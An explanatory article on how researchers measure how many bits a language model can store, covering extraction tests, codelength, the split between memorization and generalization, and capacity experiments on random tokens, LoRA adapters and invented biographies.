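# Measuring how much a language model can store: why capacity studies train on random or synthetic data

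## Why a test of storage also measures generalization

A language model's capacity is the largest amount of information about its training data, in bits, that training can store in it. Researchers usually report capacity in bits per parameter, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 3.6 bits per parameter for small models built like OpenAI's GPT-2, and the 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps that estimate. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold at most 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes, of information about its training text. Capacity matters to people who worry that models retain private or copyrighted text, and to anyone who wants to know how large a model must be to hold a given body of facts.

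Measuring how much a language model has stored is difficult because the model can produce a piece of its training data either from storage or by working it out from things it learned elsewhere. Testing whether the model produces the piece, or how well it predicts it, does not separate the two. This is why so many capacity studies train models on random strings or made-up facts.

### Tokens, probabilities and bits

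A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a good model given "Mary had a little" assigns a high probability to "lamb" and a low one to "the", even though "the" is common in English. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to make the training texts more probable. To find out whether the model has learned anything that applies to new text, researchers test it on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they left out of training.

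A language model's probabilities determine how many bits it takes to record a text for someone who has the same model. If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/8, recording that token takes 3 bits, because 3 bits can pick out one of eight equally likely options. A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a token with probability 1 takes none. In general, the number of bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of the token's probability, and the sum over all tokens is the text's codelength. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, a method that comes within about two bits of this total for the whole text. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it token by token, each time keeping a share equal to the token's probability. It then writes down a number inside the remaining interval. A probable text leaves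 a wide interval, and specifying a number in a wide interval takes few binary digits.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a draw from a known distribution. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9 has about 3.32 bits. No code can use fewer bits than the entropy on average, and a code built on the wrong probabilities uses more. Training a language model lowers its training loss, which is the average code length of the training data under the model's probabilities, so training amounts to compressing that data.

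Memorization here means information that a trained model holds about its particular training examples, beyond what follows from the general pattern of the data. Morris and colleagues call this "unintended memorization". Generalization means what the model has learned about the process that produces the data, which also helps on examples it never saw. Authors use these terms differently, and "memorized" often means only that the model output a text.

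### A line of arithmetic

Morris and colleagues give the example of a training line that asks for 2^100 and gives the answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376. If the model answers correctly after training, it may have memorized the number or learned to calculate it, so the correct answer alone doesn't show how much the model has stored.

A predictor that treats the answer's 31 digits as random needs 3.32 bits for each digit, or about 103 bits in total. A predictor that can do the multiplication and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999 needs less than a twentieth of a bit for the whole answer. Training may have reduced the model's codelength from 103 bits to nearly zero because the model memorized the digits or because it learned to multiply. Counting the reduction as 103 bits of storage is correct if the model memorized them, but overstates storage by almost the full amount if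 it learned to multiply.

In other cases, a model can infer part of a string and must store the rest. Every power of 2 whose exponent is a multiple of 4 ends in 6, so a model that had learned only this regularity could infer the last digit but would have to store the other thirty, about 100 bits. Nearly all ordinary prose is also partly predictable, because grammar and stock phrases supply part of each sentence. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker memorize the same German paragraph. Both recite it perfectly, but the German speaker could have guessed many of the words and so had less to memorize. Because the recitations sound the same, it is hard to tell from output alone how much a person or a model had to memorize.

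### Getting the text out

The most common test of memorization is extraction, getting a model to output a training text, usually by giving it the beginning. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a string as extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the tokens that precede it in the training data and always picking the most probable next token. For example, a phone number that follows the words "My phone number is" in the training data is extractable if the model outputs it when given those four words. By this standard, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its training set, an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile.

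Other definitions have a clear weakness because they let the tester use any prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* that the prompt could contain the string itself or an instruction to repeat it, so any training text might count as memorized. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* that suitable prompts can make a chat model output arbitrary text, including a preselected sequence of random numbers.

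Schwarzschild and colleagues propose counting a text as memorized only if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. This excludes text the model merely copies from the prompt, but it can still count text the model computes. They concede in a footnote that the prompt "count from 1 to 1000" yields a very long output from a very short input, and they leave such cases as a gray area. Prompting with the beginning of the text has the same problem. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the training sequences that the Pythia models could complete. They put sequences that merely repeat or count upward in a separate class, because a model can reproduce such a sequence "even if it never appeared during training".

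Estimates of how much guessing inflates the count vary widely. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts from the Pile to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, while a similar-sized model trained on the Pile completed 40%. If GPT-2's successes are a fair guide to what any model could guess, roughly 15% of the other model's successes were guesses. That share is for a test set that deliberately over-represents texts with many copies in the training data.

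Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, find a much larger share. They note that a model may continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because John Doe is a common placeholder name. By Bayes' rule, a continuation can be probable given its beginning because the two are specifically linked or because the continuation is likely after most beginnings. So they compare a continuation's probability after its true beginning with its average probability after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest OPT and LLaMA models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that the usual test labels as memorized appeared to be merely common.

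The most direct experiment is that of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token passages that each model could complete from the first 25 tokens, more than 150,000 of them for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages. (In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers repeated the design on a model called OLMo-2-1B, where many of the completed texts were software licences and other boilerplate.)

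Not all of that 40% is due to generalization. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for neighbours of a few surviving passages and found near-duplicates every time, so the information was still in the data. When they deleted anything that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, survivors fell to about 1% and shifted toward patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of what they call creative generalization. Models of this size therefore seem to reproduce very little natural prose word for word through inference alone. A more capable model could presumably infer more.

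Much of the spread comes from differences in what each group treats as inferable. The GPT-2 control removes text that a model trained on other data can complete. The test of Tiwari and colleagues also removes stock wording that a model may have absorbed from thousands of copies, even though such wording could fairly be called stored. Extraction rates also depend on the amount of training data. Morris and colleagues trained models on carefully deduplicated web text and found that with very small training sets, every sequence could be extracted from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell until it nearly equalled the rate on held-out text. At that point, all successful extraction was due to generalization.

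A model may have stored a sequence even if an attempt to extract it fails. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model when they gave it 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they gave it 450. The test is also all-or-nothing, so a model that had stored 20 of the 31 digits of 2^100 would fail. Extraction can show that a privacy problem exists, but it can't measure how many bits the model has stored.

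### Watching the loss fall

Codelength gives credit bit by bit and training lowers it, which makes the drop in training loss a possible measure of storage. But a low codelength alone does not show that a model has stored a text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues observe that any decent model of English should find "Mary had a little lamb" more probable than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

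The fall in codelength during training has the same defect, and an artificial language lets us calculate its size exactly. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built one with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every string has six tokens, one from each category. Five of the categories always appear in the same order, and a token from the sixth comes either before or after them. A naive model that assigns equal probability to all 60 tokens at every position needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits per string. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but nothing about which strings were in the training data, needs 1 bit for the position of the sixth category and log₂ 10 bits for each token, or 20.93 bits in all. Training can therefore reduce the codelength of every training string by 14.51 bits without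 the model retaining anything about any particular string, so only a larger reduction is evidence of memorization.

In their experiments, the codelengths of training and held-out strings fell together toward 20.93 bits. In the smallest model, both stayed near that level. In the larger models, the codelengths of training strings then fell below it, while those of held-out strings rose above it.

A simple fix is to measure memorization as the held-out codelength minus the training codelength. This works reasonably well while both curves stay on or above the line. Once the curves separate, the difference also includes the damage that further training does to predictions on new strings, so it overstates what the model holds about the old ones. Ghosh and colleagues use a stricter threshold, counting a string as memorized only when its loss drops below the lowest loss that a model trained without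 that string ever reaches on it. The choice of threshold even affects which strings seem to be memorized first. The group trained Mistral-7B on strings of high, middle and low frequency. Under a fixed loss threshold, the model memorized them in that order, after 6, 10 and 12 passes through the data. Under the stricter threshold the order reversed, because the frequent string shared most of its structure with the others and was largely predictable without having been in the data.

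### Errors in both directions

Counting answers that a model can infer can inflate a storage estimate without limit. For example, the one million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 have 1,999 possible answers. If a test treats each answer as an arbitrary fact, a model that gets them all right scores about 11 million bits. A network of 100,000 parameters at 16 bits each occupies only 1.6 million bits, so if it had learned to add, its score would be nearly seven times the information it could physically hold.

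Training on data with a pattern may also cause the opposite error, making a model appear to hold less than it could, because parameters that encode general rules are not available for particular facts. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study this competition in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. A fixed share of the training labels follows a rule, the rest are random, and nothing marks which is which. The trained network has to both apply the rule to new cases and recall the random labels. In the simple models they analyse, a stronger penalty on large parameters can improve performance on the rule but worsen recall, and the form of the network also affects how it divides its capacity between the two. In experiments with images, the conflict was much weaker in deeper networks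 that learn their own representations of the data. None of these networks are language models, so the size of the effect in transformers, which current language models use, remains unknown.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the memorization they measured rose as they enlarged a small training set, and later fell as the models began to generalize. Part of the fall occurred because they measured memorization against a larger model, which eventually predicted the training text better than the small models did. Whatever the cause, a measurement taken with a training set large enough to produce this fall would understate capacity.

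### Splitting the information

A definition that keeps the two parts separate comes from Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*. Write X for the training data, M for the trained model and P for the process that produces the data. H(X) is the entropy of the data, and H(X|M) is the entropy that remains for someone who has the model. The total information that the model holds about its data is the difference, known as mutual information:

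I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M)

Now imagine an observer who knows the process completely but has not seen the data. For this observer the uncertainty starts lower, at H(X|P), and covers only what is peculiar to this dataset. Memorization is the amount by which the model reduces it:

I(X;M|P) = H(X|P) − H(X|M,P)

Morris and colleagues adopt the same expression in different letters and define generalization as the remainder, the total minus the memorized part. Since the process can influence the model only through the data, the remainder equals I(P;M), the information that the model holds about the process. The total thus divides without overlap:

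I(X;M) = I(P;M) + I(X;M|P)

A seven-digit phone number drawn at random leaves an informed observer with about 23 bits of uncertainty, and a model that has stored the number removes all of it. The value of 2^100 leaves no uncertainty for an observer who can do arithmetic, so the model has none to remove, even if it learned the digits by rote. The definition classifies information by whether an informed observer could have inferred it, regardless of how the model learned it.

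Much therefore depends on the observer. Shannon's entropy ignores the work of computing, but for an observer who cannot multiply, the 103 bits are effectively random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, which would make that limit part of the definition. Natural text poses a more practical problem, because nobody can write down P.

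Researchers deal with this in four ways, which they often combine. First, they train models on random sequences, in which each token is drawn independently and with equal probability, so they know exactly how the data was generated and the model can't infer one token from another. Second, they train on invented facts, such as biographies of fictitious people with random birthdays, and count the bits in those random values. Third, they keep real text and either subtract what a second predictor could have inferred, or plant a random secret in the text and test only for that secret. Fourth, they ask about real facts that are too arbitrary to guess, so a right answer is good evidence of storage.

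## Measuring capacity on random sequences

Using random sequences removes the need to decide which parts of the data can be inferred. N sequences of S tokens each, from a vocabulary of V tokens, have an entropy of exactly N × S × log₂ V bits. If a trained model's codelength for the sequences is below that total, the difference is the amount of information the model has stored about them.

We can find an upper limit on the difference by counting the possible settings of the model's weights. Suppose the training data consist of B fair coin tosses, which gives 2^B equally likely datasets, and someone must recover the tosses from the trained model alone. If two datasets led to the same weights, that person would give the same answer for both and get at least one wrong, so each dataset needs its own setting of the weights. A model with n parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(16n) settings, so it can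 hold at most 16n bits. For example, storing 100 tosses takes at least seven such parameters.

The argument depends on the dataset being drawn at random. If a model's designers knew the 100 tosses beforehand, they could write them into the code that runs the network, and the network would output them without using any parameters. They can't do this for all 2^100 possible datasets at once. Real text falls between these two cases, since designers already know a good deal about English and choose a vocabulary of tokens to suit it.

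Models seldom recall a dataset perfectly, but the same counting argument works for codelengths. The probabilities that a model assigns to all the strings of B tosses add up to 1, so at most 2^(B−k) strings can have a probability of 2^−(B−k) or higher. The model encodes these strings in B − k bits or fewer, and they make up at most one in 2^k of all the strings. A model that has never seen a random string will therefore save 20 bits or more on it less than once in a million tries. Training picks one of the 2^(16n) settings after seeing the data, which can raise the saving to about 16n bits but almost never much further. Using random data therefore practically rules out an impossibly high score like that of the network that had learned to add.

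### Two random labels per weight

Researchers measured storage with arbitrary data long before there were language models. They began with the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the sum is positive and no otherwise. Geometrically, each input is a point in N-dimensional space, and the weights fix a flat boundary through the origin with the yes points on one side. There are 2^p ways to label p points yes or no, and Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, worked out how many of them a boundary of this kind can produce. The count is the same for any points in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent:

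C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

For four points and two weights, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings. You can check this on paper by drawing four points and a line through the origin, calling one side of the line yes, and turning the line through a full circle. The line passes over each point twice and flips its label each time, so it produces eight labelings before it returns to the start.

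Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the general formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that produces the existing labels can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly either way gives the new point either label, so one labeling becomes two. If no such boundary exists, the existing labels determine the new point's label. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(p, N−1) of the C(p, N) existing labelings become two, and C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1). Cover and Efron trace the geometry to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826.

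With twice as many points as weights, a perceptron can produce exactly half of all labelings. In a large perceptron, this fraction drops sharply around that ratio. According to the formula, a perceptron with 1,000 weights can produce all but about one in a million labelings of 1,800 points, but only about one in 100,000 labelings of 2,200 points. A perceptron can therefore store about two random labels per weight. Since a random yes-or-no label is one bit, its capacity is about 2 bits per parameter.

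Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in 1988 with methods from statistical physics. She considered all weight vectors of a fixed length and asked what fraction of them would classify p random patterns correctly. Each added pattern rules out some of the remaining vectors. As the review *Neural networks* (2023) explains, the volume of workable weights shrinks to zero at a critical ratio of patterns to weights. Gardner's method also covers a stricter kind of storage, in which the sum must clear zero by a margin κ (in units of the sum's typical size) so that the answer survives some noise in the input. The critical ratio is then

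α(κ) = 1 / [(1/√(2π)) ∫ (u + κ)² e^(−u²/2) du], with u running from −κ to infinity

With no margin, the bracket equals 1/2 and the ratio is 2. With a margin of 1, the ratio drops to about 0.52, so storing labels this robustly reduces capacity by roughly three quarters. Gardner derived the formula with the replica trick, a non-rigorous method from the physics of disordered materials. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved it in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*.

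Gardner's limit is the capacity with the best possible weights, and a given method of setting the weights may store far less. In 1982 John Hopfield estimated that a memory network of N neurons could store about 0.14N random patterns. Gardner's limit applies to each neuron separately, so the best weights would store 2N patterns, about 14 times as many.

Counting every function a network can compute gives a much higher ceiling. *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) defines capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions a network can compute as its weights vary. Weight settings that always give the same outputs count once, so the bound holds even for weights of infinite precision. A neuron with 100 yes-or-no inputs then has a capacity of between 4,950 and 10,000 bits, or roughly 50 to 100 bits per weight. But this count distinguishes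 functions by their outputs on all 2^100 possible inputs. If the inputs are picked at random beforehand, the neuron can fit arbitrary labels for only about 200 of them. A test on random data measures this smaller capacity, which is how much arbitrary information the network can store and reproduce.

### Random labels in larger networks

For large networks with many layers, researchers have mostly had to find the limit by training. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, with random ones. Several kinds of network fitted the random labels almost perfectly. One with 1.65 million parameters got 100% of the training images right and 9.78% of the test images, which is about chance level. With the true labels and the same settings, it also got 100%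 of the training images right, but 85.75% of the test images. Training accuracy was therefore the same whether or not the network had learned anything about what the images showed.

The networks still fitted the labels when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reproduced 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, but they did steadily worse on new images as the share of random labels grew. This suggests that they learned the remaining pattern and stored the exceptions.

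The result is a puzzle for theories of learning. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as evidence that networks of this kind can generalize well even though the set of functions they can represent is not simple. It is also evidence of storage, because a random label has no relation to its image and a network can reproduce it reliably only by storing it. But the experiment doesn't show the most a network can store. Fifty thousand random labels, each with ten options, carry about 166,000 bits in total, or a tenth of a bit per parameter in the 1.65-million-parameter network. Even at that level, a network can fail to learn labels it has room to store. AlexNet, another of the networks, failed to converge on random labels once Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on large weights.

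To find the limit, researchers have to increase the data until the network can take in no more. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries its internal state forward. They generated b random inputs with b random yes-or-no labels, trained a network to match them, and calculated the stored information from the fraction p of labels that it got right:

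I = b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

Random guessing gets half the labels right and scores zero. A thousand labels recalled perfectly count as 1,000 bits, and 2,000 labels recalled with 90% accuracy count as 1,062. Adding data can therefore raise the score even after errors appear. An automatic tuner varied b together with the training settings to find the highest score. This took hundreds to thousands of complete training runs for each configuration.

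Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3 to 6 bits per parameter and about 5 on average. Most designs had similar capacity per parameter, but networks limited to the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, reached only about 3.5 bits. Running a network for a few more steps before it answered raised its capacity somewhat, with diminishing returns. Even after this tuning, Collins and colleagues wrote that they could not claim to have trained any of the models perfectly.

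### Random tokens in a transformer

Morris and colleagues applied this approach to transformers. A language model predicts the data itself rather than labels, so the experiment needs only random text. They drew sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2^11, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, with 1 to 8 layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences. They then computed the codelength of the training set under each model and subtracted it from the training set's entropy. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the data.

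A result from one small dataset says little about capacity, because the model may simply have stored everything in it. So the researchers trained each model on datasets of increasing size. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off, at a height that depended on the size of the model. They took the highest value over all dataset sizes as the model's capacity. For a model with 6.86 million parameters this was 25.1 million bits, about 3.1 megabytes, or enough for some 36,000 complete sequences. (A caption in the paper gives 23.9 megabytes for this model, evidently a slip for megabits.)

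Across 16 combinations of depth and width, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. The headline figure of about 3.6 comes from a plot of capacity against parameter count, which gives an estimate of 3.64.

These models stored each parameter as a 16-bit number. When Morris and colleagues repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the raw space doubled but the average capacity rose only 9%, to 3.83 bits per parameter. The 16-bit models thus stored about 22% of the maximum given by the counting argument, and the 32-bit models about 12%. Some gap is expected because many settings of the weights produce nearly the same predictions, and training reaches only some of the others.

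If capacity works like the volume of a container, a model should store an entire dataset until it is full and a fixed amount after that. The researchers tested this with a model of about 670,000 parameters. They kept the number of sequences at 4,096 and changed their length, predicting each time that the model would store either the whole dataset or its estimated capacity, whichever was smaller. The results, in millions of bits, were:

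| Tokens per sequence | Bits in the dataset | Predicted storage | Measured storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.29 |
| 128 | 5.77 | 2.39 | 2.36 |
| 256 | 11.53 | 2.45 | 2.44 |

At 32 tokens the dataset contains 4,096 × 32 × 11 = 1.44 million bits, and the model stored nearly all of them. At 64 tokens it contains 2.88 million bits, and the model stored about 2.29 million. Quadrupling the length to 256 tokens added only 0.15 million bits to the amount stored, even though the model had a few more parameters to handle the longer sequences. The average error was 1.7% over all the lengths tested, and 1.8% in a similar test that varied the vocabulary from 128 to 4,096 tokens. The agreement is good evidence of a real limit, but a single oversized dataset gives only a rough estimate of it. In the full search over dataset sizes,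 a model of the same shape stored 2.60 million bits.

All these figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights and a better procedure might store more. Training time also matters. A million steps cover a dataset of 16,000 sequences about 128,000 times, but one of 8 million only about 250 times. In the model that Morris and colleagues tracked most closely, storage of the two largest datasets was still well below the plateau when training stopped, and they expected it to keep rising.

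The measurement could also underestimate capacity because codelength misses any information in the weights that doesn't improve the model's predictions. In addition, Morris and colleagues define capacity as the maximum over all possible data distributions, but their capacity experiments used only uniform random tokens, so another distribution might give a higher value.

### Random tokens in an adapter

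The same procedure can measure part of a model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied it to adapters, which are small sets of new weights that people train on top of a frozen model, one whose own weights stay fixed. People often share adapters as separate files, so an adapter's capacity limits how much of its training data the file can expose. LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, changes a weight matrix W into

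W + (a/r) × B × A

where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and a is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B. For a matrix with 192 rows and 192 columns, an adapter of rank r = 1 has 384 parameters, compared with 36,864 in the matrix itself.

The researchers trained adapters on random sequences of 704 bits each, mainly on top of a 2.2-million-parameter model they had first trained on Wikipedia articles. They counted a sequence's memorized bits as 704 minus its codelength, or zero if the codelength exceeded 704. Slow training can look like small capacity, so they measured capacity after different numbers of steps. The table gives the results in bits per trainable parameter. The attention and MLP matrices in the table are the two main parts of each transformer layer.

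| What they trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
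| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

Training the whole model gave 3.95 bits per parameter, in line with the 32-bit result of Morris and colleagues, while LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter. Increasing the dataset size had little effect on the total stored. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter had stored 620,000 bits when trained on either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences, and 653,000 bits when trained on 8,192. Training time mattered more. Measurements at 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% lower than at 256,000, and the last doubling of training time still added between 2% and 7%.

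As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 random sequences held out of training. These averaged less than 0.25 memorized bits each in every run on the small model. The rank-16 adapter trained on 2,048 sequences had stored about 300 bits of each, so nearly everything the method counted was specific to the training data.

An adapter's position in the network mattered as well as its size. The attention part of a layer combines information from different positions in the text, and the MLP part processes each position separately. When both adapters had about 37,000 parameters, one on the MLP matrices stored 51% more per parameter than one on the attention matrices. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter can change the prediction at a position directly, while an attention adapter has to work through averages over earlier positions. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a publicly available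 model with about half a billion parameters, where MLP adapters stored 2.27 bits per parameter and attention adapters stored 0.53. The attention adapters were sensitive to the learning rate, so other settings might narrow that gap. Rank also made a difference, with adapters on all matrices storing 2.39 bits per parameter at rank 1 and 3.40 at rank 16. No single figure for bits per parameter therefore applies to every set of trainable weights.

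Models already trained on text need extra bits to encode random tokens, because their predictions follow the statistics of text. A model that gave all 2,048 tokens equal probability would need 704 bits for each sequence. Before any adapter training, the Wikipedia model needed 1,165 bits and Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068. An adapter has to remove this excess before any bits count as memorized. When the researchers trained an adapter on far more sequences than it could hold, some runs ended with a score of zero.

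In one such run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the codelength of random sequences outside the training data fell from 1,068 bits to about 840. The adapter had partly learned which tokens occur in the data and how often, which is generalization even though the sequences are random. A measure that started from the model's initial codelength would have counted this drop of about 228 bits per sequence as storage. Starting from the true entropy avoids this mistake, but counts no storage for sequences that an adapter has learned only in part.

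On smaller datasets, the same kind of adapter stored more of the data. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98% of the bits in 800 sequences. This is close to the most that any model could store, because nothing before the first token shows which sequence is coming, and identifying it takes nearly 10 of each sequence's 704 bits. With 3,200 sequences, the adapter stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000, and the amount was still rising. Tan and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters and could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data at 2 bits per parameter.

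The frozen model can also distort the measurement. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a frozen model with random weights, compared with 2.80 on the Wikipedia model after the same training. The random model's output layer produced such small numbers that no token could receive a probability above about 2%. Recording a token with that probability takes more than 5 bits, so the adapter could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits, however precisely it had stored the sequence. The low result therefore doesn't show that an adapter needs pretrained features to store much.

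Tan and colleagues then added a single trainable number that multiplied the model's outputs before they became probabilities. With this change, the adapter on the random model stored 3.23 bits per parameter, and the one on the Wikipedia model stored 2.96. Most other adapters they tried also stored slightly more on the random model. Pretraining had therefore not increased the adapters' capacity for random data, and the first measurement on the random model was low because the scale of its outputs was fixed.

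## Measuring capacity on invented facts

People usually want a language model to recall facts, such as when someone was born or where a company has its headquarters, rather than random tokens. They also want it to answer questions about those facts however the user words them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore trained models on ordinary English sentences and randomized only the facts. They treat a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, October 2, 1996).

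Researchers invent the facts because test scores on real ones are a poor measure of capacity. On one test of world knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA model scored 63.6% and the 7-billion-parameter version 48.9%. The larger model's score is 1.3 times as high, but it may not hold 1.3 times as much knowledge, because nobody knows how many bits the tested facts contain or how often each one occurred in training. Researchers who invent the facts know both. If they also draw each value at random, a model can't work it out and must store it.

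For measuring capacity, drawing facts at random matters more than inventing them, because the details of a plausible story fit together and a model can guess some of them from the others. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a dataset of realistic documents about fictional events. Models answered questions about the events better after training on the documents, but some results suggested that they could be relying on the general character of the fictional data and not on the individual facts.

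### Counting the bits in a biography

Allen-Zhu and Li wrote short biographies of fictitious people. Anya Briar Forger's gives her birthday, her birth city (Princeton), her university (MIT), her major (Communications), her employer (Meta Platforms) and the city where she works (Menlo Park). A program draws nearly all of these independently, with every option equally likely, so the bits for each are the base-2 logarithm of the number of options:

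| Attribute | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Work city | set by the employer | 0 |
| **Total** | | **47.6** |

The work city adds nothing because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model that has learned the 263 employer-city pairs can infer everyone's work city, however many people are in the dataset. Counting the work city as a separate random fact would overstate how much the model has stored, just as counting the digits of 2^100 would for a model that can multiply.

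Names also carry information. The program picks N different names from N₀ = 160 million possible ones. Someone who knows only the list of possible names needs log₂ N₀, or 27.25 bits, to record one of them. A model that has learned exactly which names occur still can't predict whose biography comes next, so it needs log₂ N bits. This reduces the information needed by log₂(N₀/N) bits per person, which is 14 bits in a dataset of 10,000 people and 4 bits in a dataset of 10 million, where one possible name in 16 is in use.

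For a million people, each name contributes log₂ 160 = 7.3 bits. Each person then accounts for 54.9 bits, and the whole dataset for about 55 million. At 2 bits per parameter, roughly what Allen-Zhu and Li found, a model needs about 27 million parameters to store the dataset.

### From loss to bits per parameter

Most of the words in a biography don't state facts. Any model soon learns stock phrases, such as that Anya "received mentorship and guidance from the faculty" of her university. The usual training loss averages over all tokens, so it mixes progress on these phrases with progress on facts. Allen-Zhu and Li sum the loss over only the tokens that spell out names and values, rather than average it, so the result doesn't depend on how many tokens a tokenizer uses for a birthday.

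They divide the bits that the model has saved on facts by its number of parameters and call the result the capacity ratio. With losses expressed as codelengths in bits, the formula is

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − c_name) + (log₂ S₀ − c_values)] / P

N is the number of people and P the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names, and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, so log₂ S₀ is 47.6. c_name is the model's average codelength for a name, and c_values is its average codelength for all of one person's attributes together. The first bracket is the reduction in codelength for names, and the second is the reduction for attributes.

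Suppose a model with 27.5 million parameters has learned the million names perfectly but still needs 10 bits per person for the attributes. It has stored 7.3 bits per person for the names and 37.6 for the attributes, a total of 44.9, which gives a capacity ratio of 1.63 bits per parameter.

This formula counts partial knowledge. A model that has narrowed an employer down to two equally likely companies gets credit for 7 of the 8 bits. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026), which uses biographies worth 33.39 bits per person, applies a stricter rule and counts a fact only if the model completes it exactly in at least four of five differently worded biographies. That rule guards against recall that depends on one phrasing, but it scores the partly known employer as zero or as fully known, depending on the model's guess.

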